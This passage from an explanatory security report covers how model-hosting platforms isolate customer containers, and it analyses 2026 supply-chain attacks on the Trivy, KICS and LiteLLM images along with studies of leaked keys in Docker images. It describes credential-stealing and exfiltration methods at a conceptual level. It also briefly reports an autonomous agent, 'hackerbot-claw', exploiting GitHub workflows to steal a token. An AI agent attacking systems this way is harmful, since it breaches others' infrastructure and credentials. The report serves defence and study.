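Customers of a model-serving platform can't install these updates. They can ask the provider which toolkit and driver versions it runs, how long it took to install the last fix, and whether GPU set-up takes place inside a virtual machine. Nvidia supports the virtual machine approach through Kata, which starts each pod in its own small virtual machine, and Superuser reports that Nvidia repeats its usual GPU set-up inside that machine. A malicious image that exploited the toolkit there would gain administrator rights over the virtual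 machine, but would still have to break out of it to reach the host.

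## How do hosting platforms isolate containers today?

Wiz compared three platforms after escaping from its container, and only Azure kept the researchers away from other customers, probably by giving them their own machine. There are four common ways to run a customer's container: as an ordinary container, as a container on a substitute kernel, in a small virtual machine, or on a reserved machine, which is the most expensive. They differ in how much software the customer's code shares with the host and with other customers.

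All four protect the platform and its other tenants, not the keys that a company gives to a stranger's image.

### Ordinary containers

Programs use system calls to have the kernel do things such as open a file or send data over a network. In an ordinary container, these calls go straight to the host's kernel. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, which covers Google's managed Kubernetes service, the container can usually make most of the calls the host kernel offers, and the runtime often has administrator rights. A flaw in the kernel or the runtime can therefore give the container control of the host.

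Ordinary containers start quickly, use almost no extra memory and work with any GPU the host supports. They are also a real barrier to attackers. Wiz could not easily break out of one when it first tested Replicate. But Ben-Sasson and Riancho, who later escaped from containers at Replicate and Paperspace, advise platforms to add virtual machines or a sandbox such as gVisor rather than rely on containers alone.

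### A substitute kernel: gVisor

gVisor's developers describe it as an application kernel, an ordinary program that does a kernel's job for the code inside a sandbox. When that code makes a system call, gVisor redirects the call to a process named the sentry, which carries out the request itself. The sentry sometimes needs the host kernel's help, but it makes its own call rather than simply forwarding the container's. The host kernel refuses any call from the sentry that isn't on a permitted list. To escape the sandbox, an attacker would have to take over the sentry and then find a flaw in the host kernel that the permitted calls can reach.

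gVisor stops many of the usual container escapes by handling the container's system calls in its own code, the sentry. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives the example of CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runC. Even a hijacked sentry could not make the host calls that this attack needs.

A gVisor sandbox starts in under 200 milliseconds on Google's service and needs little memory. It is less suited to programs that make huge numbers of small system calls, and Google suggests virtual machines for those. Hyper-threading lets one processor core run two programs at once, which can allow one program to spy on the other. Google turns it off by default for sandboxes on Intel machines but still charges for the same number of virtual processors.

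GPU programs are harder to isolate because they have to communicate with Nvidia's driver, which gVisor can't replace. gVisor's nvproxy component copies each driver call into the sentry and then passes it to the real driver on the host. This hardly slows the GPU, but it only partly protects the host. Driver calls that nvproxy doesn't support never reach the driver, so attackers can't exploit flaws in rarely used features, but an attack on a feature that nvproxy does support still reaches it. Whether gVisor would have stopped the driver attack by IBM's researchers depends on which driver calls it used.

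Operators therefore still have to update the driver, and gVisor makes this slightly harder. Nvidia can change the layout of driver calls in any release, so nvproxy accepts only specific driver versions. An operator who needs an urgent driver fix also needs a gVisor release that supports the new driver version.

Wiz's 2024 attack on Nvidia's toolkit worked against gVisor too, because the toolkit's hook runs on the host, outside the sandbox. Google's Kubernetes service uses its own software instead of Nvidia's to connect GPUs to containers, so it may have avoided that flaw. Google also tells customers not to let sandboxed pods take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully separate them. A platform that follows this advice gives up one of the main ways to save money on GPUs.

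### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps keep it apart from the host. Small virtual machines, often called microVMs, start quickly because they leave out most of the simulated hardware of a full one. E2B runs AI-generated code for other companies. According to its *Security and compliance*, each sandbox has its own microVM, and customers share no memory or file system.

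On Google's Kubernetes service, each pod's Kata microVM takes one to two seconds to start and uses a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory. A hundred small pods would use 25 cores and about 13 GB of memory before doing any work. This overhead would matter little for a server that spends minutes loading a large model.

The main obstacle is GPU support. Google's microVMs don't support GPUs, so customers who want a sandbox with a GPU have to use gVisor. A comparison by the hosting company Northflank lists the sandboxes of E2B, Fly.io and Vercel as having no GPUs, and Northflank's own as offering them through Kata. The comparison advertises Northflank's product, but Nvidia's support for Kata shows that it can work with GPUs.

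If the GPU set-up had run inside the virtual machine, the attack on Paperspace would not have reached the host, where the powerful Kubernetes credentials were. Kata might not have protected Replicate, because it isolates the pod as a whole, and the pod included Replicate's helper, director. An attacker who controlled the virtual machine could have searched it for the queue's password. A platform that adopts microVMs should therefore move its own helpers out of the customer's pod.

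### A machine for each tenant

Azure Container Instances used this design when Unit 42 studied it in 2021. Microsoft ran a few dozen clusters in each region, and the one the researchers explored had about 120 nodes.

The design partly made up for outdated software. The nodes ran a version of runC from October 2016 with at least two known container-escape vulnerabilities, and the researchers escaped using one that had been public since 2019. On a shared node, the same version of runC would have exposed every other container.

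The customers still shared the software that managed the cluster, and both of Unit 42's routes to administrator access went through it. In the first, an internal service sent a Kubernetes token to customers' nodes, even though the nodes accepted commands without one. The second used the same service, which looked up the address of a container's node whenever a customer asked to run a command in that container. The node could edit the record that held the address, so the researchers rewrote it to make the service send the command to the cluster's control plane instead. Microsoft has since made the service check that the record contains a valid address. A platform with this design has to treat anything that a customer's node sends or edits as possibly hostile.

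A reserved machine works with any GPU, but the customer or the platform pays for the whole machine even when it is idle. The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What customers' code still shares | Main cost | GPU support | Attacks it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel, runtime and GPU driver | Very little | Full | None that exploits the kernel, runtime, toolkit or driver |
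| gVisor | GPU driver, and a limited set of host kernel calls | Some programs run slowly or not at all | Selected GPUs and driver versions | Most kernel and runC escapes; some driver attacks; not the 2024 toolkit attack |
| Small virtual machine | The host's virtualization software and hardware | Some memory and processor time for each pod | None on Google's Kubernetes service; possible with Nvidia's Kata set-up | Kernel, runC, toolkit and driver escapes, if GPU set-up happens inside |
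| Reserved machine | The platform's management software and internal network | A whole machine, busy or idle | Full | Any escape, if the machine holds no credentials that work elsewhere |

### Controls around the container

Stronger isolation would not have protected SAP, whose internal services accepted commands from anyone who could connect to them. Google Cloud warns that sandboxed code may still reach databases, other containers and storage drivers, and that operators must protect each one separately. Some storage drivers have administrator rights on the host, so a flaw in one could let code escape the sandbox.

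Platforms can remove raw network access with almost no downside, as Replicate did in 2024, because a model server doesn't need it. Google's sandboxes block it by default, and customers can't turn it back on in Autopilot, the version of Google's Kubernetes service in which Google manages the machines.

Operators need to restrict access to the metadata service separately, because a stronger sandbox doesn't always block it. Pods in Google's gVisor sandboxes can't reach the node's metadata, but pods in its microVMs can, unless the operator adds a network rule. An operator who moved from gVisor to microVMs for better isolation could therefore reopen the route that Wiz used at Hugging Face. Alternatively, each sandbox can have its own metadata service that provides only that sandbox's metadata. Google Cloud's *Security design overview* describes this design for Google's serverless products, which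 run many customers' code on shared machines.

Platforms should also give a container a service account only if it needs one. A pod in Google's gVisor sandbox can't use other Google Cloud services until the operator grants it an identity and a role.

Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from a theft. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications disclosed security incidents in October and early November 2026. In several incidents, intruders looked for the environment variables where customers keep their keys. Wiz tracked two stolen keys. Someone tested each within half an hour, but heavy use began on the fourth day for one and after a week for the other. Keys that expired after a day would have been useless by then. Short-lived keys don't help against a thief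 who acts at once, and many outside services issue keys that last until their owner cancels them.

Sandboxes around customers' containers can't stop attackers who get in with an employee's credentials, so protecting those credentials matters as much. According to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* (2026), attackers used an employee's credentials in October 2026 to enter the internal network of Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, and copied some customers' model weights and datasets. Fireworks responded by replacing credentials, removing unneeded administrator rights and restricting who could create new credentials.

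Egress control protects the company that runs the image as well as the platform. On SageMaker, a customer whose server can't run under network isolation can put the container in a private network and write rules for its traffic. AWS says that this takes extra work and that customers can get the rules wrong.

Each tenant's images belong in a part of the registry that no other tenant's code can read or change, and a build should receive a credential for that part only. The risk extends beyond researchers' tests. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* (2026) describes a break-in at Railway, which hosts applications of all kinds. On 20 October 2026 an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in Railway's build system, read files on the host and took a build credential. Railway intended the credential for jobs such as pushing container images, but another internal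 system also accepted it. The attacker used it to obtain Railway's source code, found another mistake in it, and reached a machine that could decrypt customers' environment variables. The theft affected up to 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total.

The attacker who targeted Railway read files on a virtual machine that hosted builds. Running each build in its own virtual machine would be a sensible start, but limiting the credential to one job and to the customer's part of the registry would have helped more.

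A platform can avoid much of this by accepting only weights from customers, not programs, and loading them with its own image. It also has to refuse pickle files and custom Python code, because a weights file can itself carry malicious code, as Wiz's hostile copy of GPT-2 did. Refusing custom code would exclude fairly few models, though DeepSeek-R1 would be one of them. Refusing pickle files would require many other publishers to convert their weights to Safetensors.

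The platform's own server then becomes the obvious target. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, to run code on a NEAR AI server. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker could have watched users' requests on 8 November, even those in "confidential" mode. That mode uses confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a program's memory from the host and its operator. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing can't protect against a flaw in the software running inside it. It wouldn't protect a company from a hostile image either, because the hostile code would be running inside too.

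### What the platforms disclose

Customers usually can't inspect a platform's machines, so they have to rely on what it publishes. In this table, "not stated" means the platform's description of its security doesn't mention the control, although the platform may well have it. "Ask" marks a point that a customer should settle with the provider before relying on it.

| Platform | Isolation between customers | Outbound traffic | Identities and secrets |
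|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, as of May 2024 | Containers without raw network access; type of runtime not stated | Only the internal services a model needs; internet access not stated | The helper program, not the model, holds the platform's tokens |
| Hugging Face Inference Endpoints | Not stated | Not stated | Cloud identity of the container not stated |
| Modal | Every container in a sandbox, such as gVisor or a microVM | Customers can restrict it in some products; default not stated | Customers choose which secrets to supply |
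| Runpod | Containers, with a private network for each account | Ask | Ask |
| Amazon SageMaker AI | Ask | Open by default; customers can block it | Customer's role, which the container can't use under network isolation |
| Google Vertex AI | Ask | Ask | A Google-created identity by default; customers can substitute their own |
| Azure Container Instances | Microsoft promises isolation equal to a virtual machine's; one machine per customer in 2021 | Ask | Ask |

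Modal, which runs customers' code and models on its own GPUs, says it puts every container in a sandbox by default and runs programs that continuously check the isolation. It also promises to fix critical flaws within 24 hours of a fix becoming available, and high-severity flaws within a week. On the usual scale, the 2025 toolkit flaw was critical and the one from July 2026 was high, though Modal also assesses severity itself.

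Modal leaves some of the isolation to customers, who are supposed to run untrusted code in its restricted products, limit the code's outgoing traffic and keep secrets away from it. If the company in the photo-captioner example ran the image on Modal as an ordinary program, it would have to remove the Hugging Face token and block outgoing traffic itself.

AWS divides the work similarly, but its default is weaker because it allows open internet access. Customers can also weaken isolation by putting several containers behind one address. According to AWS's *Security with multi-container endpoints with direct invocation*, these containers share one machine's memory and a storage volume, and the customer is responsible for using secure containers. A company that ran photo-captioner next to a model that reads invoices would be taking an unnecessary risk.

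Hugging Face's public description of its paid hosting service mainly covers who can reach a model. *Security & Compliance* lists three kinds of endpoint. A public one accepts requests from anyone, a protected one requires a Hugging Face token, and a private one accepts only requests that arrive over a private connection to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. These settings affect theft through the model's replies. If photo-captioner's publisher had no valid token, a protected endpoint would stop it from querying the container directly, but not from uploading a picture to the company's public website.

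Hugging Face also encrypts traffic and keeps logs for 30 days without storing customers' requests. None of this shows whether another customer's container runs on the same machine. According to Hugging Face's *FAQs*, customers can't access the machine behind their endpoint, so they can't check for themselves.

Replicate's description, by nickstenning and colleagues, is more than two years old and was written before Wiz escaped from a container on the platform. A customer in December 2026 should ask whether Replicate now uses a stronger sandbox and whether director still runs in the model's pod.

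Runpod rents out GPUs by the hour and hosts model servers. It gives each customer's containers private addresses that other accounts can't reach, and different customers' clusters have no network path between them. It still advises customers to require logins between their own services. Runpod offers large customers pools of machines kept apart from other tenants, and security reviewers can request documents from its Trust Center. Container isolation can mean anything from an ordinary runC container to a microVM, so reviewers should ask which kind Runpod uses.

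Google publishes a lot about isolation, but for products other than Vertex AI. In *Cloud Run for multi-tenant platforms running untrusted code*, Google promises strict isolation between containers on Cloud Run, its general service for running containers, and says that a separate networking system keeps tenants apart. It is reasonable to guess that Vertex AI uses similar technology, but customers should not treat that as a guarantee. Google documents Vertex AI's default identities, and the attacks by Unit 42 and XM Cyber showed why customers should replace them.

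Microsoft makes its promise for Azure Container Instances, so customers of its other AI services should ask about the particular product they use.

### Hugging Face's safeguards since July 2026

In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face has since replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the machines the intruder reached and introduced stricter admission controls on its clusters. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

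Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* (2026) reports that by November the company had also extended its monitoring, tightened its network controls and begun renewing administrators' access tokens more often. The shorter token life directly addresses the kind of theft Wiz traced. The July announcement gave no details of how Hugging Face separates one customer's running container from another's, so it doesn't fill the gaps in the table.

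Clubic also reports that open platforms could let only verified members publish models, or check developers before giving them access to some features. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, would rather avoid such limits, which would hinder independent researchers. But Solaiman acknowledges that not every platform can afford the monitoring Hugging Face uses instead.

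## Have attackers already used container images to steal credentials?

Yes. In 2026 attackers put credential-stealing code into the official images of three widely used programs: Trivy and KICS, which check software and settings for security problems, and LiteLLM, which companies use to reach language models. The attackers took over the publishers' accounts or build systems and replaced images that people already trusted. This harmed the companies that ran those images. None of the three images contained a model.

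### Trivy, 19 to 23 March

Trivy is an open-source scanner made by Aqua Security. Many companies run it in a build pipeline, the system that tests, packages and publishes their software whenever a developer changes it. Like the build machines at Hugging Face and Smithery, these pipelines hold valuable credentials.

According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated GitHub workflows in late February and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some access survived. About three weeks later TeamPCP, a criminal group that specialises in attacking open-source tools, used the remaining access.

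According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), the first malicious Trivy image appeared on Docker Hub at 18:24 UTC on 19 March, tagged 0.69.4 and "latest". Aqua deleted it about four hours later. At 03:26 on 20 March the attackers pointed "latest" at malicious content again. On 22 March they uploaded two more versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, which Aqua deleted at 01:26 on 23 March. Docker learned of the problem at about 08:00 that day. Docker Hub had accepted every upload because the attackers used Aqua's credentials.

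The code in the images collected registry tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and environment variables. Some teams also give the Trivy container access to Docker's socket, which lets a program take control of the host, as Wiz did in its attack on Nvidia's toolkit. Docker told those teams to treat the whole machine as compromised.

If the company in the photo-captioner example had scanned its suspect download with the "latest" Trivy image that week, the scanner might have stolen the company's keys before anyone started photo-captioner. The engineer's precaution of working on a machine without passwords or keys would have helped here too.

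It is hard to separate data stolen through the images from data stolen by other routes. Datadog Security Labs found that Trivy's normal release process also sent the malicious build to GitHub's and Amazon's public registries and into Linux packages. The attackers altered 76 of the 77 versions of an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. But SOCRadar has some evidence about the images. The attackers pushed versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 straight to Docker Hub, and the number of organisations newly appearing in the stolen data rose while those versions were available there.

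The Trivy attack led to at least one large data theft. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the computer security team for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud. The attackers took about 92 GB of compressed data.

### KICS, 22 April

The security company Checkmarx publishes KICS, a tool that checks the files describing a company's cloud systems for unsafe settings. At about 12:35 UTC on 22 April, an attacker logged in to Docker Hub with Checkmarx's publishing credentials, according to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026). The attacker overwrote five existing tags, including "latest", and added two for a new version, 2.1.21, that matched no release in the project's source code.

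The altered scanner still scanned correctly, so anyone checking its results would have found nothing wrong. It also encrypted its findings and sent them to an address that resembled one of Checkmarx's, labelled as routine usage statistics. Users had already pointed the scanner at files that often contain passwords, keys and the names of internal systems, so the code did not need to search the container for secrets. Egress control would probably have stopped the theft, since a program that reads local files has little need to contact an outside server.

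Docker caught this attack much faster than the one on Trivy. It monitors some repositories on Docker Hub, and the new image triggered a review within about half an hour. The reviewers saw that the version had no matching release and that the image's build record listed an unfamiliar source repository, created the day before. Docker quarantined the images, suspended the publishing account and notified what it called a "small number of users" who had downloaded them, but did not publish the number.

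Docker acknowledges that this kind of monitoring shortens the time a malicious image is available but can't prevent its upload. Deleting the image from Docker Hub leaves copies on users' machines and in companies' own registries, so Docker told users to remove them. Docker assumes that the attacker needed only a stolen credential and time, not an undiscovered software flaw.

### LiteLLM's Python package, 24 March

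LiteLLM lets a program call models from more than a hundred providers through the same interface. Developers use it as a Python library or run it as a gateway, a server that passes all of a company's requests on to language models. A gateway holds the company's keys for those providers and can read the requests.

LiteLLM's build pipeline used the security scanner Trivy. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces the attack to a build step that automatically downloaded the newest Trivy release. That release was malicious and copied the pipeline's credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026), these included the token for publishing LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python's installer downloads libraries. LiteLLM initially suspected that a maintainer's PyPI account had been compromised,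 but PyPI (2026) also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two unauthorized versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. Version 1.82.7, uploaded at 10:39 UTC, had malicious code in the gateway's main program. Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later and added a .pth start-up file, so the malicious code ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

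According to SOCRadar, the code gathered cloud credentials from the metadata service, as well as SSH keys, database passwords and keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. On a Kubernetes cluster, it used the pod's service account token to read secrets and tried to start a pod on each node with access to that node's files. It sent the results to an address that imitated LiteLLM's. If that failed, it put the stolen data in a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, so a company that blocked unknown addresses but allowed GitHub could still have lost its secrets.

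Engineers discovered the attack because a bug made the malicious code start so many copies of itself that machines ran out of memory. They traced the crashes to LiteLLM.

People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the company builds this image from a file listing an exact version of each package, a practice called pinning, so the build did not automatically pick up new releases from PyPI. LiteLLM's source code was also clean, because the attackers had uploaded their versions directly to PyPI.

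Pinned versions in the official image didn't protect people who built their own images. Anyone whose Dockerfile installed LiteLLM without a version number during the attack could have built the malicious release into their image. It would have stayed there after PyPI removed the package, and version 1.82.8 would have run its malicious code whenever Python started in a container made from that image. Some developers would not have known they were installing LiteLLM, because popular tools such as MLflow and CrewAI depend on it.

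### How many organisations did the March attacks affect?

In August 2026, several security companies analysed files from the campaign. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive to 2,488 corporate domains, while CloudSEK estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed. SOCRadar examined individual records for 2,188 organisations. It attributes the difference to how many records contain enough information to identify an organisation.

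Most of these organisations lost data before the LiteLLM attack, although news reports often describe them as its victims. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations (95%) were in the stolen data before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record dates from 19 March, eighteen minutes after the attackers published the malicious Trivy build. About a hundred organisations first appeared on or after 24 March, and the Trivy attack may account for some of those too.

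Each match in the totals means that a captured file seems to have come from an organisation's systems, not that a break-in was confirmed. SOCRadar has high confidence in 56% of its matches. In its records, 321 organisations exposed AWS access keys, 157 exposed OpenAI keys and 55 exposed Docker tokens. The Docker tokens are especially worrying because some could let a thief publish images in the owner's name.

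SOCRadar's estimate that the LiteLLM packages reached hundreds of thousands of automated installations seems too high. It is based on about 3.4 million downloads a day, or roughly 94,000 in 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been of an older, pinned version.

SOCRadar says the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials TeamPCP had stolen. SOCRadar also found a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of data from the campaign.

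### LiteLLM's official images, 21 October

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that after March, LiteLLM moved releases to a private repository, signed its images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. In October attackers got through these controls and reached the official container images.

LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* describes the steps in more detail. LiteLLM's team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter an experimental LiteLLM system and found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker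 then obtained tokens for two engineers. LiteLLM had relaxed its rules that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. Early news reports give a different cause because LiteLLM initially suspected a recently patched software flaw.

The pipeline built version 1.107.0 from a repository whose name differed from the real one by one hyphen. On Docker Hub, the tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable pointed to the malicious image from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC on 21 October. On GitHub's registry, the same tags pointed to infected images until 13:51. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, these images included the variant that runs without administrator rights.

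Operators could have received the malicious image without deciding to upgrade. By default, Kubernetes rechecks the tag "latest" every time a container starts, so restarting a gateway for an unrelated reason during those two and a half hours could have loaded the malicious image. Operators who had specified an earlier version were safe.

The malicious code was again in Python start-up files, so it ran before the gateway began work. It collected credentials for the main cloud services, Kubernetes and Docker, and tried to read the provider keys stored in the gateway's own database. Help Net Security notes that this shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove that they succeeded in any particular case. Running Python's package tool, even just to look up the installed version, would have started the code again. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM advises deleting the malicious files from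 the command line before running any Python program.

The malware sent what it found to another address that imitated LiteLLM's. A gateway mainly needs to contact the model providers its owner uses, so an allowlist of those providers would have blocked the upload, although the code could still have read the keys.

Several security companies noticed the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, but removing it took much longer. Docker Hub was still distributing the images when Socket published *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) at 13:41 UTC. Fast detection helps only if someone who can remove an image acts on the warning, or if operators see it in time.

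Wiz found that about four and a half hours after the first data left victims' systems, someone was testing AWS credentials stolen from build pipelines and Kubernetes nodes, and checking whether they gave access to AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Criminals use such access to run models at the account owner's expense. In a few cases, the intruder also listed the account's users, roles and access keys.

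Wiz estimated that the malicious Python package was downloaded about 49,000 times, and The Vanguard USA cites a report that the attack probably hit tens of thousands of users. The download figure excludes the container images and doesn't measure the number of victims, since one company's build pipeline can download the same package many times. The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

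### A flaw in vLLM's Dockerfile

Both LiteLLM attacks required stolen credentials. A flaw in the Dockerfile for vLLM, the model server that Google Cloud's custom container guide is built around, could have let in an attacker with no credentials.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54232 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the Dockerfile installed a package called flashinfer-jit-cache from its developers' own package index but also let the installer look on PyPI, where nobody had registered that name. The installer was also set to choose the best-matching version from any index, instead of preferring the first index that had the package.

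An attacker could therefore have registered the name on PyPI and supplied a different package, an attack called dependency confusion. The package's code would have run as root during the build and could have changed any file in the image. Everyone who later used that image would have run the altered server, which could have copied users' prompts, access keys and models. This attack is particularly dangerous in a popular server's Dockerfile because one build can affect many operators.

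This was a vulnerability, not a known attack. NVD published it on 22 June 2026 and reports no exploitation. vLLM fixed it in version 0.22.1. Red Hat says in *CVE-2026-54232* that it has no evidence that attackers compromised the images it shipped, and that the flaw doesn't let anyone attack a vLLM server that is already running. NVD labels its link to GitHub's advisory "Exploit", but the label means that the page describes how an attack could work.

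Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate for its own affected products, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-227* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, rates it 8.8 out of 10. Both ratings are reasonable because the possible damage was severe, but an attacker had to register the package before somebody built an image. A company that built its own vLLM image from an older Dockerfile should rebuild it with the corrected version.

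### Tools, serving software and packaged models

These incidents involve different kinds of target, and a company that defends only against malicious models would miss most of them.

| Target | Cases | Where the code runs | What it can steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools used to build or check software | Trivy and KICS images | Build pipelines and developers' machines | Publishing tokens, source code, cloud keys, scan results |
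| Software that serves models or passes requests to them | LiteLLM packages in March and images in October; the vLLM flaw, with no known attack | Production servers, and the build pipelines that install the software | Provider keys, database passwords, users' requests |
| Images that contain a model | None of these incidents | Wherever someone deploys the model | The operator's keys and data, and users' requests |

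The October attack on LiteLLM comes closest to the theft imagined for photo-captioner. People started a container from an image they trusted, and code in it immediately collected their credentials. But the image contained a gateway, not a model. The credential-stealing models that JFrog found on Hugging Face in November were repositories rather than container images, and they had no known victims. The KServe demonstration and Wiz's tests were not criminal attacks.

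Attackers have good reasons to target tools and serving software before packaged models. A popular scanner runs automatically in thousands of build pipelines, often with access to credentials, and its users expect frequent updates. Most packaged models have far fewer users, who may download an image once and keep it. A very popular model image would be a more attractive target, especially if people fetched it by the "latest" tag.

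Criminals may also have stolen credentials through packaged models without anyone noticing or reporting it. Security companies watch new releases of popular Python packages closely, and Docker monitors some of the repositories on its registry, but a little-known model image probably gets much less attention. If code in the image quietly stole a key and the thief used it weeks later, the owner might never trace the misuse back to the image.

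A packaged model can also become malicious without its author's knowledge. Suppose a researcher built a captioning image on 24 March and installed a tool that depended on LiteLLM, without pinning any versions. If the build ran during the 40 minutes when the malicious release was available, it could have installed that release. The published image would then have stolen credentials every time a container started, while the model worked normally. An operator with an image built that day can unpack its layers and look in the Python package folders for a file called litellm_init.pth. Version 1.82.7 did not include that file, so the operator should also check the installed LiteLLM version by reading the package's folder name, without starting Python.

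## How common are bad images, and can scanners find them?

A bad image may contain outdated software with known flaws, a working key that its author left in by mistake, or deliberately harmful code. Researchers have found outdated software in nearly every public image they checked, working keys in far fewer, and deliberately harmful code in less than one image in a hundred. They studied Docker Hub in general and did not count model container images separately, so their results are only a rough guide to the risk in those images.

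### Outdated software

The most common type of scanner lists the packages in an image and their versions, then looks them up in a database of published flaws. It doesn't need to run the image, but it can only find flaws that somebody has already reported, so it will miss a package that an attacker has just tampered with. A company that scanned the malicious LiteLLM release in its first half hour would probably have got a clean result.

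Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, compared several scanners. They listed 12.7 million Docker Hub repositories, each a collection of versions of an image under one name, and ranked the images by "exposure", which is an image's own downloads plus those of images built on top of it. They then scanned the latest image in each of the top 52,895 repositories, which account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads.

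Of these images, 96.3% had at least one known flaw and 93.4% had a critical one. Popular images were no safer than the others, but images updated within the past year had a median of 414 reported flaws, compared with 1,085 for older ones. Flaws also spread through shared layers. A single flaw in zlib, a compression library, reached at least 1.1 million images built on affected ones.

The exact counts depend heavily on the scanner. Three of the scanners in the study looked for known flaws, each using its own database, and all three agreed on only 2.7% of the 80.7 million distinct findings. Two thirds of the findings came from only one scanner. The best scanner alone would have missed about a third, so Kapelinski and colleagues recommend using at least two with different databases. Trivy, whose own images attackers poisoned in March, failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because many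 copies running at once competed for the same cache.

The security company Kaspersky got a lower figure from a much smaller sample, finding critical flaws in 64 of 100 randomly chosen Docker Hub images, according to IT-Online's *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities* (2026). The sample and the scanner were both different, so the gap doesn't show that images are getting better or worse. Kaspersky also points out that operators who rarely update keep known flaws, while those who update at once are more likely to install a tampered release, as many users of Trivy and LiteLLM did.

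Companies that write their own Dockerfiles have similar problems. In *Closing the Gap*, Hösl, Hofmann and Stöckle (2026) examined 11,470 Dockerfiles at one large industrial company and found at least one insecure setting in 99% of them. Half had gone more than 838 days without a change. Known flaws and poor settings don't make an image malicious, and many can't be exploited in a particular container, but they make it easier for an intruder who gets into the server to go further.

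### Leaked keys

A second type of scanner searches files for patterns. Many access keys have a recognisable form, such as a fixed prefix followed by a certain number of characters, so a scanner can find them without any information about the program that uses them. Scanners look for malware similarly, by checking files for fragments of known malicious programs.

TruffleHog, a popular tool for finding secrets, flagged 76.9% of the images that Kapelinski and colleagues scanned, but most of its findings appear to be false alarms. The researchers checked 1,100 randomly chosen findings by hand, and only three looked like live credentials: a service account key, a key that identifies an SSH server, and an access token that a program had written to its log. About 60% were package checksums and operating system data, which look random, as keys do. The rest included items such as test files and examples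 from documentation.

Even at a rate of three in 1,100, the tool's 4.9 million findings would include about 13,000 plausible credentials, or somewhere between 5,000 and 40,000 allowing for the small sample. The number of different keys will be lower because the same file can appear in many images.

Dr. Docker, a 2025 study by Shi and others, had already found the same weakness. According to Kapelinski and colleagues, it examined 33,952 influential images and concluded that 99.3% of the raw findings of secrets were invalid. It also reported known flaws in 93.7% of images, based on one scanner and a sample of 3,000.

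Testing whether the keys work is more informative. Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, a conference talk from the security company Binarly, searched more than 90,000 publishers' accounts on Docker Hub and found 98,816 different candidate keys, over half of them in seven files of application data. They tested the types of key they could by sending a harmless request to the relevant service, and confirmed that 199 keys worked. Of these, 81 were for AI services: 54 for OpenAI, 23 for Hugging Face and 4 for Anthropic. The true number of working keys is higher, because they couldn't test every type and some keys had worked when the image first appeared but expired before the scan.

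Pagani and Ivanov also searched each layer separately. If someone copies a key into an image and deletes it in a later step, the key is missing from the finished file system but anyone can still read it in the earlier layer. The engineer who combined photo-captioner's seven layers and read the remaining files would have missed such a key. Reading the combined files is a reasonable way to look for code that will run, but a company should check every layer before publishing its own image.

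Developers often delete a leaked key from an image without cancelling it. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) reports leaked secrets in more than 10,000 images in one month, including almost 4,000 keys for AI models. Three quarters of the developers who removed a secret from an image left the key active. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, found that 88% of 10,616 AWS key pairs leaked since 2022 in Docker images and other public places still worked.

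### How quickly thieves use a leaked key

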